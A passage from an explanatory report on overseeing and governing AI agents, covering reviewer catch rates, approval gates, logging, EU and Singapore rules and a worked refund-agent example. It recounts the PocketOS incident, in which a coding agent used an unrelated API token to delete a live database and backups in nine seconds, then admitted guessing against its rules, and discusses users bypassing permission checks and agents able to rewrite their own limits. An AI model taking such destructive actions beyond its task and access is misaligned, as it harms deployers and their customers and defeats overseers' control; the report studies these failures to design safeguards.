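Deciding first addresses anchoring, the tendency to be drawn towards a suggested answer after seeing it. But it makes the clerk redo part of the agent's work, so the shop would probably reserve it for expensive or unusual refunds. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They also warn that measuring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data for other purposes. A clerk who knows that her manager records the time she spends on each case can also leave the page open for longer.

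Planting errors seems to conflict with the advice of Bainbridge, who advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. The shop could reduce this problem by telling clerks that it plants errors and by planting only a few. Some extra distrust may be useful if clerks have been approving nearly everything.

Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events, since people can't watch for them reliably, and a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that wasn't feasible. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she thought the system should do it automatically. Automatic shutdown suits refunds well, because a delay of a few hours does little harm. The shop's code could suspend payments whenever the day's total was unusually high, without waiting for a clerk to notice. Bainbridge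 also noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

### The case against worrying

One of several objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. They seem to dismiss adaptation too quickly, since Claude Code's users did change their habits with experience, but it is still unclear whether the new habits are safer.

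Better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, can solve only part of the problem. Others expect them to solve all of it, and Mitchell and colleagues, who propose some tools themselves, partly agree. An explanation helps only someone who reads it critically, though, and a fluent one can lead people to trust the agent more than they should. Better software also won't help a clerk who has too many cases to review or has never learned how refunds work.

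One objection to human oversight is that it will become unnecessary once developers can make agents reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown that developers can do this, and that existing rules require oversight now. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will achieve it, because users tend to prefer confident, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. This argument applies only to training that relies on such preferences, and developers have other methods. Still, a shop that uses an agent today has to decide how to supervise it.

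### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

Requiring human oversight may achieve less than intended if people often can't catch an agent's mistakes. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggested that they couldn't. The policies therefore created a false sense of security and gave governments a reason to adopt faulty systems. When something went wrong, the blame could fall on the human operator instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it.

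The assumption is still common. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes keeping a human in the loop as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy.

Green proposes moving the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence. Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic, because some studies have found that operators do catch automated systems' errors and that training and design can help. The two positions are compatible, since requiring evidence wouldn't prevent anyone from using oversight that works.

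A shop can apply the same standard without any public process. Singapore's framework also calls for checks on human reviewers, and the shop could run one by planting errors. Suppose version C proposes 1,000 refunds a month, 20 of them wrong, and a clerk has to approve them all. If the planted errors showed that she caught 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, she would stop about three of the 20. If a clearer screen and a shorter queue raised her rate to 80%, she would stop 16. The shop would have a human in the loop in both cases, but her approval would be a good reason to let version C handle larger refunds only in the second.

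## Governance inside the system and around it

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Nobody approved the deletion, because no step required approval. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* about 30 hours later, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data.

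The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do that it needed an API token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, without realising that it could also be used to delete data. The agent sent one request, which deleted the live data and its backups within nine seconds.

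On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup while Crane helped customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data, apparently all of it, by 27 April.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had written that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab lists narrower token types that already existed, including one limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious to customers. Crane and Abdelwahab seem to mean different things by a restricted token. Most of Railway's token types restrict where a token works, while Crane wanted to restrict what it can do, so that a token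 for changing domains could never delete a volume. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion, but one limited to the live project might not have.

### Would each safeguard have stopped it?

The agent already had instructions against this sort of thing. Crane's project rules told it not to guess, and it later quoted another rule against running destructive commands in git (a tool for tracking versions of code) unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle in its instructions. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, though Crane calls this one a confession. The git rule is more informative, because deleting a volume isn't a git command, and so the rule covered the deletion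 only if the model followed its purpose as well as its wording.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. It would have stopped the deletion if Crane had been able to apply it to the token, but nobody had given the agent that token. Version C, the single refund agent, has six tools, so it couldn't use a manager's password it found in an old support ticket. A coding agent has a command line, which can use almost any credential, so its action-space includes everything it could reach with the passwords and tokens stored on the machine. IMDA suggests as a rule of thumb that people shouldn't give an agent more authority than they have themselves. That rule wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because Crane was entitled to delete his own database.

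IMDA also recommends that organisations give each agent its own cryptographically verifiable identity and tie it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. At PocketOS, the agent used Crane's token, and Railway's API handled the request like one from any other script. A separate identity wouldn't have prevented the deletion by itself, since the agent could still have used Crane's token. It would have helped if Railway had refused deletions from agents, or from any caller that couldn't show which person had authorised the deletion. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't work well for agents that act for several people with different permissions, or that launch other agents.

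An approval gate could have stopped the request if it was in Railway's software and the agent couldn't give the approval itself. Requiring the word "DELETE" to be typed wouldn't be enough, because the agent could type it. Crane suggests confirmation by text message or email. Even then, a tired person might have approved the request, as most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted commands, unless the message made clear that the volume held live customer data.

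An approval process also needs a rule for when nobody answers. IMDA recommends refusing by default if the approver is unreachable, or if the agent attempts a new kind of action that no policy covers. PocketOS had no approver, so only the rule about new actions could have helped, and only if software had checked each request against a list of permitted ones. At the refund desk, a £300 claim arriving at midnight would wait until a clerk came in.

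A log would not have prevented the deletion, but it could show afterwards where the token came from and what the agent did with it, as long as the agent couldn't alter the record. The backups show why that condition matters. According to Crane, Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one request deleted both. Railway also keeps off-site disaster-recovery copies, which a customer's agent shouldn't be able to access.

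The most useful safeguard may have been a delay that Railway already applied to deletions on its website. When a customer deleted a volume there, the deletion took effect only after 48 hours, and the customer could undo it until then. The older API route that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. A delay works even when everyone has misjudged an action, as long as somebody notices the result in time. A shop could similarly hold refunds for a few hours, though it couldn't take back an email it had already sent.

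### Limits in code and limits in words

Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". A limit set in code, like version C's payment limit, applies however the model words its request, while an instruction depends on the model following it every time. IMDA therefore prefers fixed software limits for higher-risk actions, and warns users of the personal-assistant platform OpenClaw that an agent may bypass or lose track of guardrails in its prompt.

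Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses hardware to enforce limits on its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the HR director issues a digital credential that lists the records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and a cap on the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, then blocks and logs anything outside it. Salaries and account numbers stay inside that hardware and the agent receives only reference codes, so no planted instruction could make it reveal them. The limits can't guarantee that each payment is right, because if the agent accepted a small expense claim that it should have questioned, the payment could pass every check.

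Instructions work better than code when a rule can't be written as a condition that code can test. In a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance was supposed to leave out irrelevant personal details. In a significant number of cases it included them, sometimes because it treated all the information it had as required. Relevance depends on the application, so a simple filter wouldn't solve this. IMDA suggests more specific instructions.

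A fixed rule can also allow commands it wasn't meant to. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets developers approve a type of command in advance, such as one that fetches a page of documentation. A rule that checked only the beginning of a command would also allow one that starts the same way and then creates an unexpected file, so CodeBuddy monitors for suspicious commands and can ask for approval again.

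For the refund desk, this suggests putting the payment limit in code and letting the model use written guidance to judge whether a photograph shows damage. If the model misjudges the photograph, the limit caps the loss. Some limits will have to depend on the model, and IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review for those.

### Singapore's framework

Most of these recommendations appear in version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, which IMDA published on 20 May 2026. It covers four areas:

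1. Assessing and bounding the risks: an organisation decides whether a task suits an agent at all, then restricts the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings.
2. Making people accountable: it allocates duties among its own teams and its suppliers, decides which actions need approval, and checks that the approvers are doing their job.
3. Technical controls and processes: it tests the whole workflow, releases the agent gradually, monitors it, and reviews any change that could affect its behaviour.
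4. Enabling users to act responsibly: it tells people that they are dealing with an agent, what the agent can do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. It also trains its staff and helps them keep the skills that the agent might otherwise replace.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, followed the advice on gradual release. It first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems, and blocked the agents from connecting to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. Blocking those connections wouldn't have protected PocketOS, whose agent reached Railway directly from the command line.

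Version 1.5 also added ways to check reviewers. An organisation can track how often they reject or change an agent's action, how quickly they respond, and whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. IMDA warns that a low override rate may signal rubber-stamping, and that short response times may signal fatigue or automation bias.

Both figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If 20 of 1,000 refunds are wrong, a clerk who rejects exactly those 20 has an override rate of 2%, and so does a clerk who rejects 20 correct ones. A manager can use the figures to decide where to look, but needs to plant errors to find out what a clerk catches.

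IMDA's clearest example of matching oversight to risk is Dayos, the company with the IT-support agent. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

| Share of tickets | Examples | Severity and reversibility | Who checks |
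|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Low severity, fully reversible | The person who asked confirms the fix, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Accounting-code updates, failed connections between systems | Moderate severity, partly reversible | An engineer approves the agent's proposed fix |
| 10% | Live deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | High severity, limited reversibility | People do the work without the agent |

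The scheme focuses engineers' attention where mistakes do the most harm, but "fully reversible" seems too strong a label for access requests. An administrator can withdraw access the next day, but the person will still know what they read in the meantime.

The scheme also depends on the agent sorting each ticket correctly. The agent might miss a change of permissions that is worded as a routine access request. The PocketOS agent apparently made a similar mistake when it took a live volume for a staging one. Deleting a live database would fall in the top tier under Dayos's questions, but an agent that thought it was deleting a test copy might put it in the bottom one. The tiers are therefore safer if other software enforces them, for example by preventing the agent's account from changing permissions.

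### Who answers for the harm

A payment limit or a delay can prevent a loss, but it doesn't determine who should bear one that occurs. Four companies were involved in the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic made the model, Cursor built the agent around it, Railway carried out the request, and PocketOS chose the agent and stored the token. The rental companies made none of those choices, but they were left without their bookings that Saturday.

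Crane blames Cursor and Railway and defers the question of the model's responsibility. Abdelwahab puts more weight on the token's broad access and the agent's loose interpretation of its task, though Railway changed its software. All four could have done something to prevent the deletion, so each can blame the others, as in Shavit and colleagues' example of the unwanted plane ticket.

IMDA holds an organisation accountable for the actions of any agent it deploys, even if outside companies supplied the parts. It advises deployers to settle security, performance and data protection in their contracts, and to ask suppliers for logs of tool calls and a separate credential for each agent. If a supplier can't provide these, the deployer should give the agent less to do or look for another product. This is sensible advice for a bank, but a company the size of PocketOS probably can't negotiate terms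 with Anthropic.

Knowledge is divided in much the same way as responsibility. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the model's developer has the most technical expertise, while the deployer knows the setting. The developer can't foresee every risk that appears once someone connects the model to particular tools. They also cite American experience in which software companies made users manage risks they had little practical control over.

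Responsibility can be just as unclear inside one organisation. In Aquino's *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (2026), an article for IBM, the consultant James Cook describes an agent that answers a question about parental leave. It explains the policy, works out whether the employee is eligible, suggests a plan and submits the request. If something goes wrong, HR, IT, compliance or whoever owns the process could be responsible.

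PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's case studies, assigned responsibilities in advance for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. A named owner is responsible for its use and oversight, a risk team advises on controls, the developers handle design and model changes, and specialists review each draft. That works well when a person reads everything before anyone relies on it. At the refund desk, most refunds under the limit would go out without any employee seeing them, so the shop would need an owner who is responsible for those refunds.

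### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides duties among the model provider, the system provider and the deployer. If the shop buys version C, the supplier is normally the system provider and the shop is the deployer. A shop that builds an agent and runs it under its own name may be the system provider, and the model maker's compliance work won't cover the shop, as AAIF, an industry foundation for agent technology, explains.

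A deployer can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. If the shop extended version C to decide which customers may buy on credit, the system could become high-risk under the Act, and the shop would take on the provider's duties. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original supplier would then have to share technical documents, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses.

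Article 14, the rule on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. A provider can build such measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

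These duties haven't started yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days before that and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and credit assessment, as National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI inside other products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Some rules already apply to agents, including transparency rules for agents that deal with people, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission.

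Even after those dates, Article 14 probably won't cover version C, because ordinary refunds aren't one of the listed high-risk uses. Routine coding at a car rental software company probably isn't either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system's intended purpose is decisive under the Commission's draft guidelines, and agentic systems are assessed as a whole. A supplier therefore shouldn't be able to escape the rules by splitting one high-risk system into several agents that look harmless. General-purpose systems face a stricter test. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the draft counts them as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, and that a disclaimer alone isn't enough if such uses are foreseeable.

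Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits agents even where it applies. It assumes that overseers can follow what a system is doing in real time, and can stop or reverse it. A kill switch works only if somebody has foreseen what should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a stop button would have been useless. But the article also refers to reversing a system's output, and a 48-hour delay on deletions does that quite well. Article 14 therefore allows providers to choose better measures than a stop button.

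The analysis also finds a gap between providers and deployers. Deployers have to assign competent people, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that deployers don't have to implement the oversight measures that the provider specifies. That may be too strong, because they say only that the duty to follow instructions "does not clearly extend" to complex oversight mechanisms, and a court might decide that it does. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also describes an uneven split between providers and deployers in who must reduce automation bias. Under Article 14, providers must help overseers remain aware of that bias, but a clerk who is aware of it can still approve refunds without reading them.

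Article 15's requirement for an appropriate level of accuracy is also awkward to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues note that many agents' tasks have no agreed right answer to measure against. One example is the return requests on which Borkakoty and colleagues' human annotators disagreed.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. The PocketOS case shows how hard that could be, since the inventory would have had to include a token in an unrelated file.

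Enforcement relies heavily on providers, who usually classify their own systems and assess their own compliance. In a 2023 study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Providers must report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to the system, which is difficult when the model, a tool and the deployer's settings all contributed. People who suffer harm can complain to the authorities or sue under other laws, but the Act itself gives them no right to sue. That leaves most of the work to national regulators and the EU's AI Office, which reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025 for all its tasks.

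### Singapore's voluntary approach

Singapore has so far relied on guidance for agents. In May 2026, the MP Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a move from the voluntary framework to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), named no trigger in its reply. It said that organisations shouldn't let high-stakes or irreversible actions happen without human review, and that the ministry and sector regulators would keep monitoring how agents are used and adjust the framework as necessary.

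Guidance is quicker to revise than law. IMDA revised its framework four months after the first version, while the EU needed a new regulation to postpone a deadline. But a shop that ignores the framework faces only the general law that applied before, and the ministry's reply gives no date by which that might change.

### Whether built-in controls could replace outside rules

The PocketOS case seems to favour built-in controls. A token with narrower permissions or a delay would have prevented most of the harm, whereas the EU's oversight duties hadn't taken effect and probably wouldn't have applied. Railway changed its API within days, apparently without any regulator telling it to. Code can also check every request rather than the few an inspector would see.

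However, somebody has to install those controls and leave them on. OpenClaw is permissive by default, and most users of Claude Code have loosened or bypassed its permission checks. A shop could raise version C's limit to £5,000 during a busy sale and forget to lower it. The supplier could lock the limit, but then the shop would rely on the supplier to choose a good limit and not change it.

Deployers also have more reason to install some controls than others. The deletion destroyed PocketOS's own data, so the company had a strong incentive to prevent it. The shop gains from a limit on overpayments, but a check for wrongly rejected claims would cost it money. Without an outside rule, it might install only the limit.

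Outsiders also need a way to find out whether a control works. Crane points out that Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and he discovered their limits when he lost his database. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found in *The AI Agent Index* that developers generally published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety and risk management. A developer that publishes nothing about testing may still have tested its agent, but a buyer can't tell whether it has. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents in more detail, with separate categories for autonomy and control, evaluation, and safety.

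Independent testing is more convincing than disclosure. IMDA describes how Knovel, a consultancy, tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited. Knovel logged in through seven accounts with different access rights and tried to extract information from four areas of the business, often by asking indirectly. An auditor could test version C in the same way, by asking for refunds it should refuse.

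Outside rules also depend on built-in controls, because a regulator investigating a missing refund can read a log only if the system kept one. But a log alone does little for the customer still waiting for her £40. If the shop won't show it to her, she needs a court or regulator with the power to demand it.

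## Where autonomy, oversight and governance conflict in deployment

Suppose the shop gives version C, the single refund agent, every safeguard at once. A clerk approves each refund, the log keeps everything, and the agent has the fewest permissions it can work with. Customers then wait for the clerk, the shop builds up an archive of their photographs and complaints, and any slightly unusual request goes to a person. With all these restrictions, the agent may not be useful enough to justify buying it.

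### Whether oversight cancels out the value

That complaint rests on a short argument:

1. An agent is valuable because it acts without supervision.
2. Oversight is supervision.
3. So every bit of oversight removes some of the agent's value.

People who sell agents and people who want to regulate them broadly accept that oversight can make agents less useful. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 post introducing the feature, points out that nobody can start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), also from Anthropic, adds that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that oversight can undermine the "core value proposition" of agents.

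The first premise is only partly true. Version C reads the complaint, finds the order, checks the policy, works out the amount and writes the reply. If a clerk approves the payment, the agent has still done most of the work, and the approval takes a minute or two of her time and adds some delay. The delay can be worse for an agent on a long overnight job, because one unanswered question at 11pm can hold it up until morning.

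Oversight can also be concentrated on certain actions, whereas the conclusion assumes it must be spread evenly over everything the agent does. X0PA, a recruitment-software company in one of IMDA's case studies, keeps people involved at key stages such as shortlisting and final selection. Tencent's CodeBuddy reads files without asking, and once a developer allows it to edit them, that permission lasts for the whole session. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow "impractical at scale" and recommends checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

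But IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. Taken literally, this would require a clerk to approve every refund and every email version C sends. Elsewhere IMDA describes having people approve only payments above a set amount. That is more workable, though it means allowing some irreversible actions without approval because they are small.

People who check an agent's work at only a few points can also miss what it does in between. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that a coding agent's actions may have effects that never appear in the code it produces, so someone who reviews only the code won't find them. Similarly, a clerk who approves a correct £40 refund can't tell that version C opened three other customers' records on the way.

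The argument's biggest weakness is that it compares a supervised agent with the same agent unsupervised, when often the real alternative is no agent. A shop owner who would never let software send £2,000 by itself might let version C prepare such refunds for approval, and in that case the oversight makes the agent useful. The argument is much stronger for small, routine refunds, where the owner would happily drop the clerk's reviews if they weren't worth their cost.

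### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost when

c × p × L > r

Here c is the chance that the reviewer catches an error, p is the chance that a refund is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong refund goes out, and r is the cost of one review. Suppose version C gets 0.5% of refunds wrong and the shop loses the full amount of any wrong refund that goes out. A review takes two minutes of a clerk's time at £15 an hour, so it costs £0.50. The table shows what each review saves on average.

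| Chance of catching an error | Saving on a £200 refund | Saving on a £2,000 refund |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | £0.90 | £9.00 |
| 13.6% | £0.14 | £1.36 |
| 5% | £0.05 | £0.50 |

For £200 refunds, a clerk who catches 90% of errors is worth her £0.50, but one who catches 13.6% isn't. For £2,000 refunds, a clerk who catches 13.6% is worth paying, and at 5% the shop only breaks even. The 13.6% and 5% rates are those of Anthropic's testers, overall and after 50 or more prompts respectively.

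The smallest loss worth reviewing is r ÷ (c × p), which is about £111 for the first clerk and £735 for the second. A shop with poor reviewers should therefore review fewer refunds and concentrate on the large ones. A shorter queue may also improve the clerk's catch rate.

These figures depend heavily on c, and the low rates come from a test on coding commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players did much better in a browser game about approving an agent's commands. If a clerk caught two in three errors, each review of a £200 refund would save £0.67, which is more than the review would cost. But the players missed 52.5% of the attacks hidden behind familiar script names, and at that rate a review would save slightly less than it cost. A £65 refund for a £40 kettle is probably easier to spot than a disguised command, but the shop would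 have to measure how many errors its own clerks catch to know.

The formula also counts only the shop's money, so a shop that followed it would check large payments and never look at wrongful refusals. It leaves out accountability too. A customer may want someone who can explain a decision and change it, even if that person rarely catches errors.

### Acting faster than people can intervene

A reviewer also has to be able to stop an agent in time. CNIL and CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026) describes an employee of a large technology company who watched her agent delete many of her work emails and had trouble stopping it remotely. A headline cited in the note identifies her as an alignment director at Meta and the agent as OpenClaw, so she presumably understood the risks better than most users.

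CNIL and CIANum suggest giving users a kill switch. That would help with an agent that takes several minutes to do its damage, but not with one as fast as the PocketOS agent.

A deployer can instead slow down the agent's effects. Suppose a fault makes version C send ten wrong £50 refunds a minute, and a clerk takes 15 minutes to notice and stop it. The shop loses £7,500. If the payment code limits automatic refunds to £500 in any hour, the shop loses at most £500 in those 15 minutes.

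The limit can delay refunds on a busy day. If 60 customers receive cracked kettles and claim £40 each, only 12 get their money in the first hour unless a clerk releases more. Version C can still read the other 48 claims and prepare the refunds at full speed, so the shop loses less time than it would if the agent had to wait before every step.

### Full logs and privacy

The shop needs a log to find out what happened in those 15 minutes. CNIL and CIANum want users to be able to see, for each task, which personal data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, what they exchanged and in what order. They also want agents to process only the data they strictly need, and to have memories that are limited in size or expire. Both demands protect people, but they conflict because keeping such a detailed log means storing more data.

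Suppose a customer photographs her cracked kettle with her son in the background, and mentions that she scalded her hand. A complete log would keep the photograph, the detail about her health, and every prompt that contained either. IMDA recommends that nobody be able to delete the records of an agent's failures. If version C mishandles her claim, the shop may therefore want to keep the data that she wants erased.

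Yet some logging is necessary for privacy. CNIL and CIANum give the example of a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent and can't be sure that the agent's memory no longer contains it. In version D (the team), several agents might each hold a copy of the customer's photograph. The shop can't erase every copy without a record of where the photograph went.

Treating memory and logs differently helps because an agent's memory can affect its later decisions, whereas the agent doesn't need access to the log. CNIL and CIANum propose expiry dates and a separate memory for each agent, which are good rules for memory. They also suggest comparing the agents' memories for consistency, which is hard to do while keeping them separate. Darous points out that stored conversations also add to the personal data held, so the log needs its own limits.

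For instance, the log could record that version C examined photograph 8812, accepted the damage and paid £40 under a particular version of the policy. The photograph could be stored elsewhere with a deletion date. Terminal 3's payroll system similarly keeps its permanent record of the agent's steps separate from the salaries and account numbers.

This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Once the photograph is gone, nobody can check whether version C misjudged it. Customers whose claims version C refused need that check most, and some may complain months later. The shop could keep photographs from refused claims for longer, but it would then hold the most data about the people it turned away.

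### Narrow permissions and useful agents

Another customer with a cracked kettle has guests coming at the weekend and wants a new one rather than a £40 refund. None of version C's six tools can send a replacement, so the agent can only offer the refund or pass the case to a clerk. A seventh tool could send replacements, but it would also let anyone who can fool the agent get free goods. Each new tool may be sensible by itself, but after a year of additions version C could have far more power than anyone intended.

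Keeping permissions narrow takes continual work. Anthropic calls sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Singapore's GovTech at first blocked its coding agents from connecting to outside tools. It is now gradually adding approved connections, starting with the design program Figma. It also dropped a requirement for complicated local software that had made the approved route harder to use.

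People may switch off controls they find too troublesome, as many Claude Code users have. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files, and in 80 of them the software had approved the actions automatically. Some users chose automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

Narrow limits can also make an agent more useful. GovTech lets developers run agents in a sandbox where some commands don't need approval, because the sandbox limits the damage an agent can do. The shop could let version C offer replacement kettles without approval, if the tool's code sent only the same item, and only to the address on the original order. The customer with weekend guests would get her kettle, and a fraudster couldn't have a more expensive one sent to himself.

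### Whether software can replace the human reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, relies on an automated classifier. In the company's experiment, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. It is unclear whether an automated reviewer that outperforms humans should satisfy a rule that requires human oversight.

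The argument for automated review is that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, so anyone who insists on a human reviewer who catches fewer problems is accepting extra harm just to have a human in the role. People also still control the automated reviewer, since they write its rules and decide what it may approve. Anthropic says that no mode of Claude Code automatically approves certain actions, and that a user's rule blocking a tool applies in every mode.

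A human check may also add very little after a good automated one. If a classifier caught 89% of version C's errors, the share of refunds reaching the clerk with an error would fall from 0.5% to 0.055%. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5% of the commands that got past the classifier. At those rates, the clerk's £0.50 review would save about £0.06 on a £2,000 refund.

Those savings depend on the classifier doing as well elsewhere as it did in Anthropic's experiment. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested several automated reviewers on other dangerous tasks and got much worse results. On one benchmark, harm occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks with five reviewers that judged commands from their text, compared with 19.7% with no reviewer. On another, harm occurred in over 60% of dangerous tasks with Claude Code's auto mode and two other systems.

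The paper attributes these failures to a lack of information rather than strictness. Its system, CAPER, gives the reviewer a report of what a command would do. CAPER blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and only 1.0% of matching commands that were safe. Without the report, its reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe commands.

A classifier also couldn't replace human overseers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can oversee these systems effectively, though a classifier could help them do so.

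Token human review doesn't satisfy European law either. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone. Citing the EU court's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA credit scores, CNIL and CIANum conclude that human involvement must be real and influence the outcome. A £40 refund probably isn't significant enough for Article 22, but a decision to refuse someone credit may be. In such a case, neither the classifier nor a clerk who approves everything is enough, because no person is really deciding.

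Changing the reviewer of an agent's actions can also put a company in breach of its own rules. Hightower (2026) points out that if a company's security control is "the developer approves each action", that control lapsed when auto mode became the default. The company may be safer than before, but its written description of how it supervises agents is no longer accurate.

Software can be used to catch mistakes if tests on the relevant work show that it can do so. A person is still needed to answer to a customer whose return is refused, or to decide that the returns policy is unfair and change it. When both are needed, the contract should specify them separately, for example by requiring that the software catch a minimum share of planted errors and that a named manager reconsider disputed refusals.

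### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers think people should always keep some control, however good the software becomes. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. Two of its four authors, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, later co-wrote the paper on how oversight degrades the overseer.

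The researchers compared how 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety, fare as systems become more autonomous. The risks grow as people hand over more control, and an agent with complete freedom to write code could override its controls. Some benefits also grow, but the researchers found no clear benefit from full autonomy, so they prefer semi-autonomous agents. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

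Supporters of full autonomy hope it could help explain human intelligence or compensate for human mistakes. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. The paper argues that if anyone builds such a system, people should still keep some control over it.

The paper's argument about control is its strongest. If an agent can rewrite its own limits, every other safeguard depends on the agent not doing so. The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is weaker, because it is based on a review of research and product marketing rather than on measurements. The paper also accepts that accurate systems can become more efficient as they gain autonomy, but doesn't show why efficiency would stop improving just short of the highest level.

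The missile example supports keeping people in charge of a rare, catastrophic decision when they have independent evidence to check. It doesn't show that a clerk should approve every kettle refund. The paper wouldn't require that approval, since version C can't write code and is well below the paper's highest level.

Coding agents are harder to classify. One that writes and runs code inside a sealed test environment stays within limits set in advance, so it isn't fully autonomous by this definition. The PocketOS agent was also supposed to stay within a test environment, but it found a token that let it reach the live database. Whether an agent is fully autonomous can therefore depend on whether its limits hold, as well as on what its developers intended.

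### Setting the conditions in advance

People can also do much of their overseeing before an agent starts work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research leader whose agent answers dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose the benefit of having an agent, but if she only looked for individual mistakes, she could miss a harmful pattern. The agent might have a good reason to decline each meeting, yet over a week it could turn away mostly students, who tend to ask at short notice.

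Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" in advance, let the agent work within it, then inspect the results and revise it. An agenda has four kinds of content. For version C, it might include:

- Purposes: put right what the shop got wrong.
- Limits of authority: refund no more than £50, and only for items in the claim.
- Considerations to weigh: a customer who writes briefly or in poor English may still have a good claim.
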